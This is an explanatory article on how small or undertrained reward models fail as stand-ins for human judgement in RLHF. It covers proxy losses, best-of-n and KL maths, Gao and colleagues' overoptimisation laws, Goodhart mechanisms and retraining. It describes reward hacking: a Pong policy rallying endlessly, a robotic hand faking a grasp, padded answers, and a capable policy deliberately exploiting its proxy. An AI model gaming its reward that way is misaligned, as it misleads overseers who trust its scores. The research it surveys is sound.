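# How small or undertrained reward models fail as stand-ins for human judgement

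## What a reward model is and what limits it

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would rate the output of another AI system. Developers train it on a sample of human judgements, then use its predictions in place of human ratings to train the other system, usually a language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies have used it to build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often call the reward model a proxy. The standard it should predict is the gold reward, and the system that learns from its scores is the policy.

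How well a reward model stands in for human judgement depends a good deal on its size and how much training it has had. A reward model with few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or few training examples makes more mistakes, and a policy trained to score well tends to drift towards outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Why a network replaces the raters

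In reinforcement learning, a policy produces an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Getting useful results takes a very large number of trials. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked contractors which of two video clips, each one or two seconds long, showed better behaviour in a simulated robotics task or an Atari game, and fitted a network to the answers. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the network scored the rest. For the Atari games, 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing, so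 further savings in labour would have brought little benefit.

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Each of their main policies went through 1 million trials, while the published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Collecting the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 hours, the lowest reading, each comparison took nearly two minutes. At that pace, one person would need about fifteen working years to make the million judgements for a single training run.

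### From comparisons to a single score

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Stiennon and colleagues took a model that could write summaries and added a final layer, with random initial weights, that outputs one number. The resulting model takes a post and its summary together and scores the summary as a whole, not its individual words or sentences. Most of its ability to understand the summary comes from the earlier training. Training on human comparisons of summaries has a narrower purpose, which is to teach the model to use that ability to predict which summaries people prefer.

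In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general requests to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the reward model had many more comparisons than prompts to learn from. The policy then trained on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

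People find it easier to compare two things consistently than to give each a consistent mark, which is why the labels are comparisons. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns them into scores. If the proxy gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice.

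If the proxy scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap of 0.8 gives A a 0.69 probability of being chosen. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.37, and the training step pushes r_A up and r_B down in proportion to 0.31, the probability the proxy gave to B. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.17, and the push is in the opposite direction and more than twice as large. A proxy that scored every answer in a pair equally would have a loss of 0.693, the same as a coin flip, which is a useful baseline for reading experiments on weak proxies.

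The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a raw score has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero. A label also doesn't record how much better the winner was. The reward model has to infer large gaps from how consistently raters prefer one sort of response to another, so it treats a careless label as evidence about quality. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. For a pair with a gap of 8, this assumption reduces the loss from one mistaken label from about 8 to about 3, and the mistake changes the scores much less.

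### Two ways of optimising against a proxy

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a finished proxy, and it requires no further training. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy had 12 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. With n at 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n at 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gao and colleagues warn that results on single questions are erratic, but a larger n does give the proxy more chances to overrate a response, and best-of-n keeps whichever response scores highest.

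Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the versions discussed here an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that the proxy scored well, in many small steps, each starting from where the last one ended. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the proxy's score:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the post, y the summary, π the policy under training and π₀ the policy before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows when π produces a summary that π₀ would rarely have written. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the proxy was trained on. Either method can lead to overoptimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

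Averaged over the responses of the new policy, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 3 nats means the new policy's responses are typically about 20 times (e³) as probable under the new policy as under the old one.

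For best-of-n, the usual formula for how far the policy moves is log n − (n−1)/n. The derivation ranks every possible response by its proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draw is equally likely to land at any rank u, while the best of n draws lands there with density n·u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio of new to old probability, and the average logarithm of that ratio is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 10 this gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so a hundred times as many samples moves the policy only about four times as far.

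Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The most the policy can do, however large n is, is always give the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the n samples rarely repeat, which is normal for responses of a paragraph or more but not for yes-or-no answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the same expression as a bound and, according to Beirami and colleagues, extends it to models with continuous outputs.

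KL figures for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable. In the summarisation work, best-of-512 reached 5.2 nats, and the two final reinforcement learning policies reached 14 and 18. Best-of-n would need more than 3 million samples per prompt to reach 14 nats, but this does not mean that reinforcement learning optimised the proxy that much more. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without changing either the proxy score or the gold reward.

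### Three sources of error

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward model could not match its raters exactly because it had "limited capacity" and had learned from a small number of comparisons drawn from a narrow range of summaries. Any neural network can also fall short because its training stopped before it had learned all it could from its data.

Capacity is what a network of a given size can represent, however it is trained. A typical proxy passes the text through a fixed stack of layers once, then outputs a number. In the summarisation project, the model with 1.3 billion parameters had 24 layers and the one with 13 billion had 40. A judgement that needs more steps than the stack allows, such as checking a long calculation line by line, may be out of reach however many examples the proxy receives. Generative judges, which write their verdict as text, can spend more computation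 on hard cases. Gao and colleagues trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, found that they did little better than chance, and dropped them from the analysis.

With too little data, a reward model can be large enough to represent the raters' judgement and still learn a different one, because the comparisons also fit many other judgements. The range of behaviour the comparisons cover matters as much as their number. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Comparisons collected throughout training, as the policy's behaviour changed, worked much better.

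Optimisation failures are harder to detect, because you can't tell from the finished network whether training could have produced a better one. Stiennon and colleagues trained on each of their comparisons once. They tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on held-out data, because both the order of the examples and the initial weights of the last layer affected the result. A team that trains only one reward model with default settings has no such protection against a poor learning rate or an unlucky seed.

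Changing one factor at a time helps to tell these errors apart, and Gao and colleagues did this for small datasets. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, barely better than the coin flip's 0.693. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, with the same number of training steps as the four passes, gave 0.655. In that range the proxies had too little data, and more training steps could not make up for it. "Undertrained" can mean too few examples or too few steps, which have different remedies.

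Experiments that compare reward models of different sizes are hard to interpret when the larger models also received more pretraining compute. The models of Stiennon and colleagues were each pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so a model with 13 billion parameters received about ten times as much as one with 1.3 billion. If the larger proxy predicts raters' judgements better, the cause may be its greater capacity or its additional pretraining compute, and comparing sizes alone cannot distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues also built their proxies from pretrained models, so the same caution applies to their results, including the two failures below 3 million parameters. Separating the two causes would require networks of different sizes with equal pretraining compute, or networks of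 one size with different amounts of it.

### What it costs to score a response

Even if larger proxies are better, a small one takes less compute to run. For each token it reads, a network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so scoring takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. Best-of-1,000 on a thousand prompts requires a million scores, which at 500 tokens per response means processing 500 million tokens, not counting the prompts.

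| | Proxy of 1 billion parameters | Proxy of 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for a million responses | 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time at 10¹⁴ operations a second | just under 3 hours | about 8 days |
| Memory for the parameters, at 2 bytes each | 2 GB | 140 GB |

The speed in the table is a round number for illustration, but the ratio of 70 holds on any hardware and applies again to every new policy a team trains or tests.

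The computation saved by a small proxy matters less once the policy's own computation is counted. A policy of 70 billion parameters needs at least 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to write those million responses. A proxy of equal size roughly doubles the total, while one of 1 billion adds about 1.4%. Doubling is a large increase but feasible, and Stiennon and colleagues kept their proxy and policy the same size, at up to 6.7 billion parameters. As policies grew, the proxy could be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters, and the reward model that Gao and colleagues later borrowed from that project had 6 billion. Using a small proxy is therefore a choice about how to allocate computation, and whether it is a good one depends on how much accuracy is lost.

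### Mistakes that belong to the raters

All the errors described so far are failures to predict what raters would say. The raters can also be wrong, and a perfect proxy would reproduce their mistakes. Some of the error is inconsistency between raters. In the summarisation data, two raters who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time. If raters judge independently, even a proxy that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater's label at most about 83% of the time. A score of 75% on such data is therefore at most about 8 points below the limit. More labels per pair can reduce the noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three raters, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%, though they usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs.

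Averaging across raters doesn't remove errors they share. An earlier project by some of the same researchers produced summaries that its raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Instructions can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluation. Even a reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly would have passed the training priorities on to the policy, so making the model larger would not have corrected them.

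Experiments in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human exclude this problem by design, because whichever response the gold model scores higher counts as better. For a riddle about something full of holes, a search through 30,000 responses ended on a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the answer "a sponge".

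## Proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimised until they fail

When the gold reward comes from a model instead of people, scoring another response costs almost nothing, so researchers can track the gold reward throughout optimisation. Gao and colleagues used this setup to measure how far a policy can optimise a proxy before the gold reward starts to fall, and how that point changes with the proxy's size.

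### The experiment

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model, the proxies and the policy all started as pretrained GPT-3 language models. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had also been trained on demonstrations written by people. It generated 100,000 pairs of responses for the gold model to label, of which 90,000 were used to train the proxies and 10,000 to test them.

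Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n ran up to n = 60,000, which by the usual formula is a KL divergence of 10 nats from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means responses are on average half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's.

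With both methods, the gold reward rose at first, before overoptimisation began. Because Gao and colleagues left out the two smallest proxies, the results apply only to proxies large enough to have learned something useful about how the gold model scores text.

### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, they found that the gold reward follows

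R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets the size of the early gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both come from fitting the measured curves, and each method has its own pair of values.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the square root. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy's KL divergence from its starting point is K nats, a standard inequality limits its average gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So even a perfect proxy can raise the gold reward only in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' units σ is 1, so α for best-of-n should not exceed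 √2, or about 1.41, if their gold scores are roughly normal.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It predicted the result well when they later ran the experiment with n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small changes to the policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse, so they kept log d, for which they offer no derivation.

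Each law has a peak where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at

d = α/2β, with height α²/4β.

It is back at its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

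d = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd.

The table works this out for invented coefficients, first with α = 1 and β = 0.25, then with β halved.

| | Distance d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, β = 0.25 | 2 | 4 nats | 1 |
| Best-of-n, β = 0.125 | 4 | 16 nats | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.25 | 20 | 403 nats | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.125 | 1,097 | 1.2 million nats | 137 |

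Halving β doubles the height of the best-of-n peak. Under the reinforcement learning law, the formula for the peak's height has β inside an exponential, so the same change multiplies the height by 27, to an average improvement of 137 standard deviations. That prediction is not credible. The law summarises curves over a limited range of d, and a small error in β greatly changes the height of a peak outside that range.

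### What changes with the size of the proxy

Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so going from 3 million to 30 million parameters lowered β by about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning it hardly changed, so Gao and colleagues could use one value for every proxy. In the reinforcement learning fits, a larger proxy therefore makes the gains last longer but does not make early optimisation more productive.

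A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further away, but there is a peak whenever β is above zero, so a larger reward model postpones overoptimisation without preventing it. How much the delay helps depends on the optimisation method. In the invented example, best-of-n reaches the weaker proxy's peak at 4 nats, with about 150 samples per prompt, and the better proxy's peak at 16 nats, with about 24 million. No one will draw that many samples for one prompt, so the better proxy is safe in practice. It gives much less protection under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and a peak at twice the d takes only about twice as long to reach.

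The logarithmic trend cannot continue indefinitely, because β would reach zero at some finite size and then become negative. This experiment also has a natural end point at 6 billion parameters, where the proxy would have the same architecture as the gold model, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the gold scores exactly. No network size is known to make this possible for human judgement. Extending the line to β = 0 would not show that a proxy of that size is safe to optimise without limit.

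Reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ less when their results are plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL. On that scale, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but reaches a higher peak gold score. Its much larger KL at that peak therefore doesn't show that it exploits the proxy more.

### Noise reduces the gain but does not reverse it

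Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used the same classification to interpret their two coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players.

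Suppose a proxy's score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Take a response with a proxy score of 4. X and Z have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their expected values given that total must be equal, and each is 2. By the same argument, a response with score s has an expected gold reward of s/2. When the variances differ, the expected gold reward is

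s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward, though noise makes the gain smaller than the proxy score suggests. With equal variances and a gold standard deviation of 1, best-of-10 gives an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average gold reward of 1.09. Best-of-1,000 gives 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect proxy would have given an average gold reward of 3.24 with the same thousand samples, so noise reduces the possible gain by 29%, and this percentage is the same at every n.

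In the best-of-n law, this noise lowers α from √2 to 1 and leaves β at zero, while the proxy's score rises with a slope of 2. Gao and colleagues therefore measure regressional Goodhart by the difference between the proxy score's slope and α. Because their gold curves did fall, they conclude that the noise must have had a different distribution or that another mechanism was involved.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the first possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their proofs concern heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the gold reward has a much lighter tail, a very high total score almost always comes from one very large error and carries hardly any information about the gold reward. As the threshold for selecting responses rises, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to its starting value. *On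 Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that, with power-law errors, the goal and the measure are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

So independent noise can undo the gain if its tail is heavy enough. But it cannot push the average below the starting level, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one.

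Real reward models do not seem to have such tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to normally distributed, and so were the larger model's scores on text from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats and gained roughly 0.02 in average reward.

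Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves to dependence between the proxy's error and the gold reward, meaning that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad ones. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### How a shortcut makes the gold reward fall

Extremal Goodhart produces this kind of dependence. Optimisation moves the policy out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated and into one where their relationship is different. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra words stop helping past some length.

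A small invented model shows how this produces the best-of-n law. Suppose the starting policy's responses average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 25 and a normal distribution. Let L be a response's length in standard deviations above the average, and let the gold reward be

0.707L − 0.125L².

Suppose the proxy has learned to score a response by its length alone. The gold score rises with length only up to about 171 words, then falls as padding outweighs information.

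The training comparisons give the proxy little evidence against the rule "longer is better". If two responses differ only in length, the longer one is worse only when their lengths average more than 171 words. This happens in about one in 30,000 random pairs from the starting policy, so a training set of 90,000 comparisons would contain around three counterexamples.

Now optimise the policy against this proxy. The policy with the highest average proxy score at a given KL divergence shifts the whole distribution of lengths upwards by √2 × d standard deviations. Averaging the gold reward over the shifted distribution, and subtracting the starting average, gives

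R(d) = d(1 − 0.25d).

This is the law with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first row of the table. At d = 2 the average response has 171 words and the gold reward is at its peak. At d = 4 the average is 241 words, the gold reward is back where it started, and the proxy's score is twice its value at the peak. The proxy's early success and later failure both occur because it learned a slope but not the bend. The slope is right for ordinary lengths, which gives α, and the missing bend gives β.

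The same shape appears with other shortcuts. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that for small KL, and under mild conditions, the gain from optimising any fixed proxy is approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

A is √2 times the covariance of proxy and gold, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B measures the first bend in their relationship, with a correction when the proxy's scores are skewed. Setting α = A and β = −B gives the best-of-n law. Many imperfect proxies would therefore be expected to produce an early rise that begins to flatten, and a good fit to that part of the curve does little to identify which shortcut is responsible. B can also be positive, in which case the gain accelerates at first.

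Choi and colleagues checked the formula against human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the other 70%. Using both coefficients gave smaller errors than using A alone. The test covers only the beginning of the curve, up to 0.10 nats. The usual formula gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, so even the smallest case of best-of-n lies outside the tested range.

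A proxy's errors can also do damage even when they favour no feature on average. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average, have any error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses that the proxy overrates, and strong optimisation brings the gold reward back to its starting level. If the large errors fell on bad responses instead, the gold reward would end up below that level.

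Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β, and they interpret its decline in larger reward models as a gradual improvement in robustness. This is plausible because a very small network may be unable to tell an informative long answer from a padded one, and so rely on length, while a larger network can represent the difference. The experiment measured β but did not identify the shortcuts that the proxies used. However, in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

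Length can mislead in another way, which Gao and colleagues class as causal Goodhart. Informative answers may be both better and longer, even though length itself doesn't improve quality. A proxy that rewards length will then select padded answers that are no better than short ones. They expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data, with quality rising less than the proxy's score suggests but not falling.

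### Larger policies, KL penalties and retraining

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. It did not appear to exploit the proxies' weaknesses sooner, since its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies.

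Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and both policies are small by current standards. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a survey of how alignment problems change with scale, still cites these two policies as the evidence on how policy size affects optimisation against a separate reward model. It also cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one, but under methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

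Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a run with a penalty had a higher proxy score than a run without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, so ending an unpenalised run at the same KL would have given the same gold reward. A team that doesn't know where gold reward peaks may still want a penalty to limit how far the policy moves, but on this evidence the penalty does not produce better responses than early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, so even the runs with no explicit penalty were somewhat constrained.

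In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve any average proxy score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It can do this by producing responses that score above some very high value t with probability c/t. This adds about c to the average however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty based on the Rényi divergence instead, which limits the influence of such extreme scores. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so this penalty is mainly a precaution.

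Retraining the proxy on the policy's latest outputs attacks the problem more directly, because it brings the new kinds of response into the training data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning law. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new proxy for each round, and suppose α and β stay the same throughout. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. The k rounds together give

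R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Setting the slope to zero again shows that the peak is now k times further out and k times higher. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, four rounds would move the peak from d = 20 to d = 80 and raise its gold reward from 5 to 20. Retraining doesn't change the loss from noise, which α captures.

The formula predicts that adding rounds increases the benefit without limit, even as each round gets shorter, because the law's slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues note that the formula must break down beyond some number of rounds.

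In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 million and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, they collected new comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. But the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version they tried.

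The most reliable version kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each time. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up. Neither assumption held here, because the proxies improved as comparisons accumulated and the policy restarted each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, worked worst. Those policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues ran every round to its full length, whereas the formula divides a fixed distance into short stages. Their experiment suggests that retraining works much better before a policy has overoptimised than afterwards.

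### From a gold model to human judgement

The laws describe how well small GPT-3 models imitate a larger GPT-3 model, which for several reasons is easier than predicting human judgement.

The labels contained no noise, so even two responses with almost equal gold scores received a consistent label, while human raters often disagree about such pairs. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling the labels according to the gold model's confidence and found the results noisier. For a given number of comparisons, human labels should therefore produce a weaker proxy than the laws suggest. The general pattern seems to survive noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 300,000 comparisons with similar random labelling, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The relation they found between the number of comparisons and the peak gold reward kept its form, with a slightly looser fit.

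The shared origin of the models is harder to correct for. The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture and came from the same series of pretrained models, so features that the gold model relied on were probably easy for the proxies to learn. The models may also have shared blind spots, which would not show up as errors. Both effects would make the proxies look more robust than they would be if measured against human judgement. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

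Aouad and colleagues avoided most of this overlap. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and applied best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. They also found smooth relationships, but their fits describe how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, not how β depends on proxy size. They approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of responses instead of training a policy.

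Wolf and colleagues did train policies. Like Gao and colleagues, they found that the gold reward fell under strong optimisation and that a larger proxy (160 million parameters) outperformed a smaller one (70 million). These two proxies differ in size by little more than a factor of two, and Aouad and colleagues' proxies span a factor of seven. Gao and colleagues' experiment is therefore still the main evidence that β declines slowly across a thousandfold range of sizes. Differences in pretraining compute may still explain part of that decline.

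*RePO* (2025), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, fitted the functional form to win rates judged by GPT-4. It replaced √KL with the average margin by which training separated preferred responses from rejected ones. The fit was good, but a curve with two free coefficients and a single peak can match many patterns that rise and then fall, so the result adds little support for the law.

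The gold reward also does not always fall. A proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n with that proxy never lowers the gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example and summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. The shape of the curve therefore has to be measured for a new proxy and a new task. An immediate decline would be a particular problem for anyone relying on the laws of Gao and colleagues, because stopping early would not leave a gain.

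The policies of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which would be adversarial Goodhart, the fourth type in the classification. A more capable policy might work out how the proxy scores responses and write ones that exploit it. It could then reach the proxy's worst errors without passing gradually through the milder ones. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might then break down, and advised caution in extrapolating from them.

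## Proxies trained on too few comparisons

In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a policy for the Atari game Pong sometimes learned to rally endlessly without trying to score when its reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. The labels came from a program with access to the game's true score, so they were all correct.

This reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons. Another, trained on only 3,300 collected throughout training, produced a policy that came close to one trained on the true score, so the problem was too little variety in the comparisons rather than too few of them. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so clips of its play probably showed many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could fit nearly all the labels by penalizing misses, but a policy that never misses can't earn any more reward under that rule, even by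 winning points.

In their standard runs, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest from later play. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000, so that new behaviour had enough influence on it. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, they were leaving out almost half.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested different numbers of comparisons, from about 1,100 to 6,800, in nine games. Some policies first learned from demonstrations, which were recordings of human play. In Hero, policies without demonstrations did not improve with more comparisons. In Q\*bert, a policy with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations take the policy further into a game, so the clips people compare show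 more of it. Demonstrations also teach the policy directly, and the experiment does not separate the two benefits.

Wasted comparisons matter because each one provides so little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, and less when the answer is easy to predict, as it usually is for mistakes the policy no longer makes.

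### Fewer than 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of every size on datasets of different sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, none did much better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimising against them barely raised the gold reward. Above that number, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The same policy wrote the responses for training and testing, so a lack of variety in the data was not the main problem.

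The larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to do better than chance, even though a larger pretrained network would normally be expected to start with more useful knowledge about text. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to this setup.

Gao and colleagues used the repeated passes described earlier to test whether the threshold reflected a minimum number of training steps, whatever the data. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one made no difference to the gold reward after optimisation, while making one pass over 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially. The loss after one pass over 2,000 comparisons is what a proxy would get if it were right 56% of the time and equally confident about every pair. The equivalent figure is 57% for four passes over the same data and 64% for one pass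 over 8,000 comparisons.

More training steps would have wasted computation here, even though a loss close to that of random guessing could reasonably suggest that training had stopped too soon. The test covers only four passes and a narrow range of dataset sizes, so the number of steps could still matter in other settings.

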